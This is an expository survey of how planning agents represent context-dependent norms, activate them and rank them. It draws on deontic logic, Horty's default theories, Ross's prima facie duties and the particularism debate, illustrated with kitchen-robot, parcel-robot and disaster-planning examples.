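# How planning agents handle norms that depend on context: activation, priority and transfer

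## Norms, instances, activation and priority

People who share a home, a hospital ward or a road follow norms, which are mostly unwritten rules about what one must, may and must not do in a given situation. Norm-aware planning, a part of artificial intelligence and robotics, builds these rules into machines that choose sequences of actions. Both the rules that apply and their order of importance change with the situation. Researchers have approached the problem through formal logic, planning algorithms, surveys of what people expect and, more recently, tests of language models.

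Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, simulated a small example of this in the video game Minecraft. A household robot is watching a kitchen when the stove catches fire and, at the same moment, a child walks in and heads for either the stove or the window. If the child is near the fire, the robot first leads the child away, then returns to put the fire out. If the child is far from the fire, the robot puts it out first. When there is no fire, the robot stands still, even if the child walks up to the stove. The child followed a script, so the simulation is evidence that a program can behave this way but doesn't test whether people would want it to.

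### The parts of a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms, such as queuing, from habits, such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do without insisting that others do the same. Planning researchers mostly leave the community out of their formal definitions and treat a norm as a requirement, prohibition or permission that holds in some contexts.

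Context here means the features of a situation that determine which norms apply and how they rank. Malle and colleagues list the room, the time of day, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. A task can also be a context. In an example from *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), a traveller violates a norm by passing through London on a trip from Aberdeen to Paris.

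"Keep children away from fire" is a norm. "Keep this child away from this stove" is a norm instance, which is the norm applied to particular people, objects and times. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) formally defines a norm as having a modality (obligation or prohibition), a condition that contains variables, and an action. Whenever replacing the variables with actual objects makes the condition true, the norm yields an instance with the same modality and those objects filled in. Two children near the stove therefore give two instances of one norm.

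A norm's activation condition is what must be true for the norm to be in force. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an obligation that holds in circumstances *q* becomes active when the agent can infer *q* from its knowledge base, its store of facts and rules. Activation therefore depends on what the agent can infer, so an obligation that holds when there is a fire does not become active if the robot's sensors miss the fire.

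A norm goes out of force when its deactivation condition is met. Often this condition is just the activation condition becoming false, as in Krishnamoorthy's model, where the fire norm lapses once the fire is out. Other norms last for a fixed time. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Once someone detects poison in the water, the agent must stop water distribution for 2 time units, and after any detected shock it must not build a shelter within 3 time units.

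Krishnamoorthy's full definition of a norm has eight parts. The right-hand column below applies them to the fire norm by way of illustration.

| Part | What it fixes | The fire norm |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Obligation, prohibition or permission | Obligation |
| Scope | The states in which the norm can apply at all | Any state with the robot at home |
| Content | The state that the norm requires, forbids or permits | The fire is out |
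| Activation condition | What puts the norm in force | The robot sees a fire |
| Deactivation condition | What takes it out of force | The robot sees no fire |
| Sanction | A penalty for violation, and any limit on later actions | A cost in the robot's calculations |
| Issuing authority | Who laid the norm down | The owner |
| Priority | Importance relative to other norms | Depends on where the child is |

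A driver who commits an offence may face both halves of the sanction, a fine and the loss of the licence that later trips would need. Notation varies between authors. Krishnamoorthy writes P for prohibition and F for permission, while *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses P for permission and F for prohibition. Some definitions also have fewer parts. Shams and colleagues use five (the modality, the action that switches the norm on, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty cost) and do not list priority separately, because the penalty serves that purpose.

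A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot obey all the norms in force. Krishnamoorthy's narrower formal definition requires two active norms to contradict each other about the same state, as when one obliges the robot to be in the bathroom and another forbids it to be there. In the kitchen example, the robot cannot both put out the fire and move the child in the same few seconds, but no norm forbids either action, so the example does not quite fit this definition. It fits Malle and colleagues' description of a conflict, in which every action violates at least one norm, as long as both norms call for action at once.

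While the robot leads the child out, it puts the fire norm on hold. Krishnamoorthy describes the norm as "cached", and the robot returns to it once the child is safe, if the fire is still burning. An outranked norm therefore differs from a deactivated one because the robot still has to deal with it.

### Three designs for priority

Priority is the rank of a norm or norm instance relative to the others when they conflict. A planner can work without priorities. For example, the simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) queue obligations and satisfy them in the order in which their preconditions came true. Such an agent would deal with the fire first if the fire started first, regardless of where the child was.

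The simplest real ranking gives every norm one fixed number. *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, by Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, uses this ranking in an earlier version of the same planner. Priority 1 is the highest, and when norms conflict, the robot complies with the highest-priority norm and violates the rest. In the kitchen, a fixed ranking can lead to the wrong action whichever norm ranks higher. If the child norm does, the robot escorts the child out even when the child is at the window and the fire is spreading. If the fire norm does, the robot fights the fire even while the child reaches for the flames. The paper notes in a footnote that priorities may depend on context and culture.

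Narrowing the activation condition avoids this problem. If the child norm activates only when the child comes close to the fire, a fixed ranking produces the right behaviour in both versions of the story. In one of Krishnamoorthy's own examples, there is a fire in the hallway, and the norm of protecting the owner activates only once the owner approaches it. But a child at the window is still in a room with a fire, and a planner whose child norm is inactive attaches no penalty to leaving the child there. If two routes to the extinguisher were equally quick and one let the robot usher the child out on the way, the robot would have no reason to prefer that one.

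The 2019 thesis moves to a second design, which gives each norm a priority in each context. The priority of norm *n* changes from a number π(*n*) to a function π(*n*, *c*) of the norm and the context *c*. Both norms can then stay in force while their order reverses depending on the child's position. This design requires more to be specified. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 contexts, and each could in principle have its own ranking, so a designer will usually want the system to learn rankings from examples and extend them to new contexts.

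If two children are in the kitchen, one beside the stove and one at the window, a sensible order is to move the first child, put out the fire, and then see to the second child. No ranking of norms can express this order, even one made for this exact scene, because the norm about children would have to rank both above and below the norm about fire. The third design therefore attaches priority to norm instances. Krishnamoorthy claims that priorities can vary "even between instances of the same norm", but the program assigns one value to each class of norm in each scenario, which is the second design. A designer could get the right order by splitting the child norm into one for near children and one for distant children, but this works only for distinctions the designer foresees.

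### Planning and the Markov decision process

Planning means working out, before acting, which actions lead to a goal and what drawbacks they have. When actions can fail, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each move. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

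Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from the hall to the study. The states are hall, bedroom and study. From the hall, the robot can go through the bedroom, which always works and takes two moves. It can also try the crowded corridor, where each attempt gets it to the study with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. Every move or attempt has a reward of −1, the run ends in the study, and there is no discounting. The corridor takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, compared with 2 moves through the bedroom, so the optimal policy is to go through the bedroom.

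Now suppose that someone is asleep in the bedroom and a norm forbids the robot to enter. The planner adds a penalty of 1 to the cost of entering. The bedroom route now costs 3 and the corridor still costs 2.5, so the optimal policy changes to trying the corridor until it works. The policy also includes an action for the bedroom, which is to go on to the study, in case the robot is ever there.

The example has three states only because the sleeper stays asleep. If the sleeper can wake up and leave during the run, the planner must also track whether the norm is active, which doubles the number of states to six. Each further on-off condition doubles it again. This growth is the main computational obstacle that Krishnamoorthy's planner is meant to avoid.

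Some norms concern a whole course of events instead of a single move, and they can be stated in linear temporal logic (LTL). "Always *p*" requires *p* at every step, "eventually *p*" requires it at some step, and "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to come true at some step and *p* to hold at every step before then. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) combines norms in this logic with MDPs. The choice of operator can determine whether norms conflict. "Eventually the fire is out" and "eventually the child is safe" are compatible because the robot can satisfy them in either order. The conflict in the kitchen arises when one of the norms uses "always", as in "always keep children away from flames".

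### Weights, lexicographic orderings and partial orders

The penalty of 1 in the parcel example is a weight, a number for how bad it is to violate a norm. The planner can add it to the numbers for a plan's other drawbacks and trade them off against each other. Shams and colleagues give the shelter prohibition a weight of 5 and the water obligation a weight of 10, next to gains of 25 for running a hospital and 18 for setting up a survivors' camp. Their agent picks the plan with the best total, even if that plan violates a norm. With weights, a large enough benefit can justify violating any norm. Under these weights, three violations of the shelter prohibition are worse than one violation of the water obligation, so a designer who did not intend that should have chosen different weights.

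A lexicographic ordering rules such trades out. The planner compares plans on the top norm first and looks at the next norm only to break ties. If the parcel robot ranks the sleeper's privacy above speed, it keeps trying the corridor however crowded it gets. With a success rate of 1 in 100, it makes 100 attempts on average, whereas the robot with the weight of 1 would have gone through the bedroom long before then. The political philosopher John Rawls ordered his two principles of justice like this, with basic rights above the distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) raises the standard objection that a massive benefit for the worst off might well justify a trivial violation of rights. The problem is worse for planners when outcomes are uncertain. If the top norm is to minimise the risk to a child, a difference of one in a million in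 that risk settles the choice, so the lower norms hardly ever affect it.

Some designers prefer not to rank every pair of norms. A partial order might put the child's safety above both the furniture and the owner's privacy without ranking those two against each other. The planner can then discard any plan that is worse by this order, but if several plans remain, it may have to choose between them some other way.

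A planner can also skip the comparison and use norms as a filter. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the agent chooses a plan, then executes it only if it can prove that the plan is permissible in the current context. Norms used this way can only prevent actions, so a kitchen robot with only such norms would need a separate goal to make it move towards the fire.

### Ross's prima facie duties

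In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that there are several basic kinds of duty, that they have no fixed ranking and that none is absolute. He listed fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, and called these prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it had no other morally significant feature. The actual duty depends on all the features together. Such duties would now be called defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but can give way. Logicians later formalised this pattern as default reasoning.

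Ross gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. On the way, the person could prevent a serious accident or help its victims, but only by missing the appointment. Ross holds that the person should help. The promise still has force, so the person feels compunction about breaking it and owes the friend some amends, much as the fire norm in the kitchen remains in place for when the robot comes back. Ross also thinks one should keep a promise if keeping it would do 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would do 1,001 for another. In his view, only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

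Ross declined to assign numerical weights to duties. He did think that some duties outweigh others by default, above all that the duty not to injure others outweighs the duty to benefit them. Beyond that, he saw no general rules for comparing duties in a particular case, and he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." He added that this perception is highly fallible but is the only guide we have.

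Rawls complained that a theory which lists principles without a reasoned way to weigh them is only "half a conception". Ross held that loyalty to the facts of moral experience matters more than a tidy system. That is a respectable position in moral philosophy, but it is harder to accept for someone who has to write the function π(*n*, *c*). A program has no perception of the relevant kind, so its designers must supply a substitute, either by stating the weighing themselves or by having the program learn it from people's judgements.

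## What logic shows about conditional norms and changing priorities

Conditional norms such as "If you have borrowed something, return it" have an if-then form, but new facts can remove the duties they create. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never removes a conclusion. If B follows from A, then B also follows from A and C, whatever C is. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, recall a case from Plato's *Republic* in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a person who has since gone mad. The borrower had a duty to return the weapon, but the news of the madness removes that duty.

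A second problem with the ordinary reading is that in classical logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. So when you have borrowed nothing, "if you have borrowed something, burn it" would be a true statement about your duties.

Forbidding the step from A to "A and C" altogether would make norms useless as guides, because every real situation contains facts that a norm does not mention, such as the weather or the colour of the carpet. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, illustrates what is needed with an example about table manners from the philosopher John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if there is asparagus on your plate, you ought to eat with your fingers. When asparagus is served, the ban on fingers is overridden, but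 you should still keep your napkin on your lap. A child who knows only the ban on fingers should assume that it covers asparagus too. The agent has to extend each norm to new circumstances by default, unless something it knows prevents this.

### Duties that arise from a violation

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about norms that apply only because someone has violated another norm. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, calls these contrary-to-duty norms. The puzzle consists of four sentences:

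1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, cannot preserve both properties. It treats something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where a world is a complete way things could be. Jones goes in every ideal world, by sentence 1, and he tells his neighbours there too, by sentence 2, so he ought to tell them. But sentences 3 and 4 together imply that he ought not to tell them. The system does not allow contradictory obligations, so the four sentences are inconsistent in it.

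Rephrasing removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant. If sentence 2 is rephrased in the form of sentence 3, as "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them", it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because its condition is false. If sentence 3 is rephrased in the form of sentence 2, as "it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he does not tell them", it follows from sentence 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world.

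The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the obligation operator, the if-then connective, the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. In a time-based solution, Jones ought to go and to tell his neighbours while he can still leave, but once it is too late, he ought not to tell them. In a later version by James Forrester, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Separating the obligations by time does not help here, because the killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment.

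Another solution treats "B is obligatory given A" as a single unit, written O(B/A). It is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. For Jones, the worlds can be ranked from best to worst: he goes and tells them, he goes without telling them, he stays at home and says nothing, he stays at home after telling them he is coming. Sentences 1 to 3 are all true under this ranking. Sentence 4 puts Jones in the lower half of the ranking, where the best he can do is say nothing, but he has still violated his duty to go.

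The parcel robot from the previous section, which must keep out of a sleeper's bedroom, shows why a planner needs to distinguish contrary-to-duty norms from exceptions. Suppose the robot also has the norms "if you are in the bedroom, move quietly" and "if the smoke alarm sounds, go in and wake the sleeper". Moving quietly is a contrary-to-duty norm, so a robot that enters quietly for no good reason has still done wrong. The smoke alarm creates an exception, so a robot that enters because of it has done nothing wrong. A planner that confused the two kinds of norm could excuse every quiet intrusion as an exception or penalise the rescue as a violation.

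### Ranking worlds by goodness and by normality

Ranking worlds by how good they are handles violations well but exceptions badly. Suppose one of the best worlds overall had asparagus in it. Nobody there would eat with their fingers, because of the general ban. But that world would also be among the best worlds with asparagus, where people do eat with their fingers. This is a contradiction, so none of the best worlds has asparagus, and the logic yields a duty not to be served any. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". For the robot, the same argument would produce a norm against the smoke alarm sounding, even though nobody issued such a norm.

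James Delgrande's earlier method of ranking worlds avoids the fallacy but also loses the general ban on eating with fingers. Logicians call this loss the drowning effect. It is a practical problem when checking whether an agent has complied with its norms, because an agent cannot violate a norm that no longer exists.

Parent combines two rankings of worlds, one for how good they are and one for how normal. In the goodness ranking, which uses Delgrande's method, breaking a general norm is not a violation if the agent follows a more specific norm that overrides it, so eating asparagus with one's fingers is as good as eating soup with a spoon. The normality ranking records what usually happens, such as that people do not usually eat asparagus, and gives precedence to more specific expectations. With both rankings, the ban on eating with fingers can hold for normal meals without forbidding asparagus.

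Parent also gives an exact test for when one norm overrides another. The two norms must require incompatible things given the fixed facts, the overriding norm must have the more specific condition, and it must be possible to comply with the overridden norm while that condition is true. The last requirement separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty norms. You can have asparagus on your plate and keep your fingers off it, so the asparagus rule overrides the general ban. The norm "kill gently" does not override the norm against killing Jones, because Smith cannot comply with that norm if he kills him.

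However, specificity can rank two norms only when one condition implies the other. In the kitchen example, neither "there is a fire" nor "there is a child in the room" implies the other, so the ranking has to come from something other than specificity.

### Horty's default theories

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic to explain what reasons are and how they support actions. A default is a rule with a premise and a conclusion, and it supports the conclusion unless something interferes. A default theory with fixed priorities consists of a set of facts, a set of defaults and an order on the defaults, which may leave some pairs unranked. To find out what the theory supports, one picks a set of defaults to rely on, called a scenario, and checks every default in the theory against it:

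- The scenario triggers a default if the facts and the scenario's conclusions together imply the default's premise.
- The scenario conflicts with a default if the facts and the scenario's conclusions together imply that the default's conclusion is false.
- A second default defeats the first if the scenario triggers it, it ranks higher, and the two conclusions are incompatible given the facts.

A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that it triggers and does not conflict with, and that no other default defeats. Horty adds a condition that stops defaults from supporting each other in a circle. An extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of an acceptable scenario and everything that follows from them.

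The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default supports the conclusion that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and another supports the opposite conclusion because he is a Republican. Without a ranking there are two extensions, one for each conclusion. If the Quaker default ranks higher, only the extension in which he is a pacifist remains.

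In Horty's account, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. The fire therefore remains a reason to fetch the extinguisher even when the norm about the child defeats the norm about the fire. This matches how the kitchen robot puts the fire norm on hold and returns to it later.

With fixed priorities, the order is an input to the theory. Horty's second version makes it an output. Each default gets a name, and the language can express statements such as "D2 outranks D1", so a default can have a statement of this kind as its conclusion. The kitchen then needs five defaults:

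| Default | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | There is a fire | Put the fire out first |
| D2 | A child is in a room with a fire | Lead the child out first |
| D3 | None (always triggered) | D1 outranks D2 |
| D4 | The child is close to the fire | D2 outranks D1 |
| D5 | None (always triggered) | D4 outranks D3 |

Suppose the robot sees a fire and a child at the window. These facts trigger every default except D4. D3 ranks the fire norm above the child norm, so D1 defeats D2, and the robot should put the fire out first. The acceptable scenario consists of D1, D3 and D5.

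Adding the fact that the child is close to the fire triggers D4, which contradicts D3 about the ranking of the two norms. D5 ranks D4 higher, so D4 defeats D3. The child norm now outranks the fire norm, so D2 defeats D1. The acceptable scenario is D2, D4 and D5, and the robot should lead the child out first. The added fact has reversed the ranking, although no norm has come into or gone out of force.

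A scenario now implies its own ranking of the defaults, so it has to pass the test under that ranking. The old scenario of D1, D3 and D5 fails once the child is close to the fire. It includes D5, so it implies that D4 outranks D3, and D4 is now triggered and defeats D3. A sixth default could restore the original order if there is a fireproof screen between the child and the stove, and a seventh could rank the sixth above D4.

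Lawyers reason about priorities in much the same way. A later statute normally prevails over an earlier one, and a federal statute over a state one. When a later state law conflicts with an earlier federal law, lawyers need a third principle to rank the first two. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses Horty's format for an agent that learns its defaults from feedback.

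### One ranking, three sets of duties

Even an agreed ranking of norms may not settle what an agent should do. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a puzzle of Horty's. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers. The Captain, who ranks lowest, orders that the heat be on during the winter. The Major orders that the window stay shut during the winter. The Colonel, who ranks highest, orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on.

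Liao and colleagues compare three procedures that logicians have used to apply such a ranking.

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, as long as the result is consistent. At the start the only fact is that it is winter, so the Colonel's order does not apply yet. Greedy first applies the Major's order, which requires the window to be shut, and then the Captain's, which requires the heat to be on. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but opening the window would contradict O'Reilly's duty to keep it shut, so Greedy leaves that order out.

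Reduction starts from a guess about the final set of duties. It takes every norm whose condition holds under the guess, drops the conditions, and applies the norms in order of rank. The guess is accepted if it matches the result. Suppose the guess is "heat on, window open". All three conditions hold, so the Colonel's order is applied first and requires the window to be open, the Major's order is blocked, and the Captain's order requires the heat to be on. This matches the guess, so it is accepted. The guess "heat on, window shut" fails because the same three conditions hold and the result again requires the window to be open.

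Optimization first selects which norms to obey. It works from the highest rank down, keeping each norm that is consistent with the facts and the norms already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heat is off, and then the Major's. It drops the Captain's order, because turning on the heat would bring the other two into conflict. The only remaining duty is to keep the window shut.

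| Procedure | O'Reilly's duties | Whose order goes unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heat on, window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heat on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window shut | The Captain's |

Greedy gives the least attractive answer, since it has O'Reilly disobey the most senior officer when he could have obeyed him. The choice between the other two is harder. Optimization has O'Reilly disobey only the most junior officer. The case for Reduction is that nobody senior to the Captain has objected to heating, and the clash is over the window, where the Colonel outranks the Major. Horty's test for an acceptable scenario also gives the Reduction answer. If O'Reilly relies on the Captain's and the Colonel's orders, the Colonel's order defeats the Major's. If he relies on the Captain's and the Major's orders, the heat is on, which triggers the Colonel's order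 and so defeats the Major's again.

Many planners make this choice without their designers noticing. A planner with a lexicographic ordering would compare O'Reilly's four options by violations of the top norm first, then the next. Turning the heat on with the window shut violates the Colonel's order. Opening the window violates the Major's, whether the heat is on or off. Leaving the heat off and the window shut violates only the Captain's, so the planner chooses that, in line with Optimization. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three orders give the same result. If a designer thinks O'Reilly should heat the room and open the window, ranking the officers correctly won't make a planner of this kind choose that option.

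Liao and colleagues explain the disagreement by treating each chain of norms as an argument. One chain leads from winter to heat, by a norm of rank 1, and then to an open window, by a norm of rank 3. The other leads from winter directly to a shut window, by a norm of rank 2. Under the weakest-link principle, a chain is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm, so the shut window wins because 2 is higher than 1. Under the last-link principle, a chain is as strong as its final norm, so the open window wins because 3 is higher than 2. They prove that, for any complete ranking without ties, the weakest-link principle gives the same duties as Greedy and the last-link principle gives the same duties as Reduction. To reproduce Optimization, they must add a rule that rejects any argument containing a norm outside the set to be obeyed.

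Reduction can also give more than one answer when the ranking is complete. One of Liao and colleagues' abstract examples can be retold with a party. The host's norms, from lowest to highest rank, are to invite Bob, not to invite Bob, to invite Carol if Bob is coming, and to invite Bob if Carol is coming. If the host guesses that both will come, the top norm supports inviting Bob, and the guess is confirmed. If the host guesses that Bob will not come, the two norms about Carol don't apply and the norm against inviting Bob outranks the norm for inviting him, so this guess is confirmed too. An agent using Reduction would need some other way to choose between the two guest lists.

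### Can narrower norms replace a changing ranking?

If there are finitely many contexts, a designer can write the context into each norm and keep one fixed ranking, so a sceptic might say that priorities which change with context are unnecessary. For every norm and every context, the designer writes a new norm that applies only in that context and gives it the priority the old norm had there. In any given context, only the new norms written for it are in force, and they have the same order as the old norms did.

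The drawback is that *n* norms can turn into as many as *n* × 2^*k* when there are *k* yes-or-no features. For example, ten norms and 11 features can give up to 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 norms.

This is an upper limit, and the real number is often far smaller. In the kitchen example, two norms and one feature could give four norms, but three are enough because only the child norm has to be split. When only a few features affect the ranking, rewriting takes little work. Designers can also reason with a default theory while building the system, then compile it into fixed norms that run faster.

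The equivalence holds only if the context is settled before the norms apply. In the officers' puzzle, whether the heat is on depends on which orders O'Reilly follows. If "the heat is on" were one of the features, the designer would have to know which orders O'Reilly follows before knowing which of the narrower norms were in force. The designer would therefore still face the choice between Greedy, Reduction and Optimization, in a different form.

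A rewritten system also cannot reason about its priorities, because the ranking is now a list of numbers without the reasons for them. If asked why it moved the child first, the robot could report only that one norm had a higher number than another. With the default theory, it could cite D4, that the child was close to the fire.

The rewritten system is also harder to change. Suppose the owner decides that one norm should outrank another whenever a guest is in the house. In Horty's system, this takes one new default and perhaps a statement of how it ranks against older ones. In the rewritten system with 11 features, a guest is present in 1,024 of the 2,048 contexts, so the designer may have to revise the priority of up to 2,048 narrower norms, two for each of those contexts.

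Missing information is also a problem for the narrow norms. If each one requires a definite value for all 11 features, a robot that cannot see where the child is cannot show that any of them applies. The default theory still gives the robot something to act on, because D3 puts the fire first unless the robot learns that the child is close to it. That may be the wrong default for a kitchen, and a cautious designer might reverse it.

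A milder kind of rewriting adds exceptions to a norm one at a time. Piazza and Sabatini have developed a proof system for this, in which each step of a proof carries two lists, one of things that must follow from the facts and one of things that must not. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer. To exempt prayers at night, they add "it is night" to the second list. The lists let a reasoner check whether a norm applies at the step where it is used. Piazza and Sabatini prove that the system derives exactly the obligations that belong to at least one extension.

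They defend this permissive standard by arguing that a stricter one would throw out obligations too early. The permissive standard suits a reasoner who wants to know which duties are defensible, but an agent that has to act may still need to choose between them, since two incompatible duties can each belong to some extension. In the version of default logic that the system builds on, adding a default never removes a conclusion that some extension already supports. A new exception therefore has to be added to the older rule's list of exceptions, whereas in Horty's system a new, higher-ranked default can defeat the older rule without anyone editing it.

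### The particularist challenge

All these methods assume that general norms exist and that the difficulty is ranking them. Moral particularists deny that moral thinking needs general norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* places Ross halfway between particularism and generalism, because he accepted general principles about what counts for or against an act but none about which act is right overall. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, rejects both kinds of principle.

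Dancy's central claim is holism about reasons. As PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* reports it, a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count on the opposite side. Normally, having borrowed a book from you is a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy holds that I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. Similarly, the pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a torturer takes in the act makes it worse.

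If this is right, a function that assigns each norm a priority in each context can lower the rank of "return what you borrowed", but it cannot turn that norm into a reason for doing the opposite. Adding exceptions does not obviously help. "Return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it" fails if the lender stole the book from a library but is about to take it back and apologise, and that exception will have exceptions of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds the historical argument that generations of able philosophers have looked for true moral principles and none of their proposals has won wide agreement.

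Horty replies that reasons can behave as Dancy describes even if they come from general rules. The clearest case is one of Dancy's own. An object that looks red is probably red. But suppose I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Then an object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Three defaults produce this pattern. The first lets us conclude that an object is red if it looks red. The second lets us conclude that an object is blue if it looks red to someone who has taken the drug. The third excludes the first default for anyone who has taken the drug.

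Horty calls this last device exclusion. A defeated default still provides a reason, though a weaker one, while an excluded default provides none. Dancy draws the same distinction about the stolen book. Under three fixed, general rules, the same consideration has supported opposing conclusions in different contexts, so holism does not imply that there are no principles.

Particularists claim both that reasons vary with context and that no finite set of principles captures when an act is right. Horty's reply shows that the first claim does not establish the second, but it does not refute the second. Dancy could give up the argument from holism and still maintain that the list of exclusions never ends. He could cite the history of failed principles as evidence, although this evidence is weak, since philosophers have not reached wide agreement on particularism either.

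A different reply, from deontic logic, is that a principle with exceptions can still be a principle. The particularist's examples are aimed at rules that are supposed to hold in every case. In Parent's semantics, the ban on eating with one's fingers has an exception for asparagus but still applies to soup. To refute a default norm, a critic would have to show that it is wrong in normal cases. The stolen book example does not show that the norm of returning what one has borrowed is wrong in normal cases.

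Some particularists allow default reasons, which count unless something undermines them, to avoid an awkward consequence of their view. If any feature can be a reason in some context, then the colour of someone's shoelaces has the same standing as the fact that an act would kill them. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are either implausible or too weak to avoid this consequence. They recommend that particularists give up the underlying assumption that almost any consideration might count as a reason.

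Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, considers defining default reasons by what is normal, and argues that "normal" cannot simply mean "frequent". In a town where most lenders are thieves, most borrowed books could be stolen without that being normal. How widely a default reason holds then depends on contingent facts about the world, which a theory of reasons should not try to settle. Vayrynen concludes that default reasons do not favour particularism over its rivals. His point implies that a planner cannot decide whether a norm holds by default just by counting how often people override it, because the count also depends on how often exceptional circumstances arise.

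## Planners that switch norms on and off

A planner has to determine which norms are in force now and which will be in force at each step of a plan. If the third step triggers a duty that the fifth step would breach, the planner should detect this before the robot takes the first step.

Krishnamoorthy describes a life cycle in which a norm can be active, violated, in contradiction with another norm, expired or revoked. An expired norm can become active again, as the fire norm does when another fire starts, but a revoked norm stays inactive unless someone reissues it. Planners differ in what causes a norm to change state and in how well they predict these changes.

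### Actions, states and rules as triggers

In the earthquake planner of Shams and colleagues, an action activates a norm, which stays in force until a deadline. If the agent starts to detect a shock at time 3 and detection takes 1 time unit, a ban on building a shelter begins at time 4. The ban lasts 3 units, so it ends at time 7. Detecting another shock creates another instance of the ban with its own deadline.

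Because actions take time, the designer also has to decide what counts as meeting a deadline. For example, an agent that must stop the water complies if it starts by the deadline, but an agent that must block the main road has to finish by then, because the road stays open until the action ends.

For every plan that achieves at least one goal, the planner adds the values of the goals achieved and subtracts the penalties for violations. The earthquake example has three such plans. The first only runs the hospital and is worth 25. The second also sets up the survivors' camp but violates two instances of the shelter ban, so it is worth 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The third achieves both goals without a violation and is worth 43, so the agent chooses it.

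Some norms need a state to trigger them because no action is suitable. Shams and colleagues mention an obligation to open a dam. The obligation begins when the river rises above one level and ends when it falls below another, however long that takes. Most of the earlier planners with conditional norms in their survey use states to start and end norms, but Shams and colleagues leave this to future work in their own planner. A designer can always turn an action-triggered norm into a state-triggered one by using the state that the action brings about. The reverse is harder because some states, such as a high river, can arise without anyone acting.

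Shams and colleagues avoid this problem by making detection an action. Detecting poison triggers the water obligation, but the agent can choose not to test the water. Neither goal requires a test, and testing can only add a possible penalty, so a planner that maximises the total has no reason to do it.

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, uses rules that create and delete norms as a plan unfolds. In its example, an agent planning a refugee camp gathers intelligence about a site, clears the site or pays someone else to clear it, and then builds the camp and its roads. Under one such rule, gathering intelligence at a certain spot might create a norm about where the agent may clear land. A norm can also create another norm, as when an obligation to build a camp creates an obligation to build a road.

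The planner keeps a record, called an enactment state, of the norms in force and the choices already made. After each step, it applies the rules to get the next record. If the plan doesn't specify where a step takes place, that step can lead to several records. Suppose gathering intelligence anywhere creates norm A, doing so at position (5, 6) also creates B, and doing so at (7, 8) also creates C. The planner then has to continue from three possible records, which contain A alone, A and B, or A and C.

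Norms in this system only govern how the agent does something. For example, an obligation about clearing land means that if the agent clears land, it must do so in the stated place. The system therefore cannot oblige a kitchen robot to put out a fire. It could only oblige the robot to use the extinguisher rather than water if it fought the fire.

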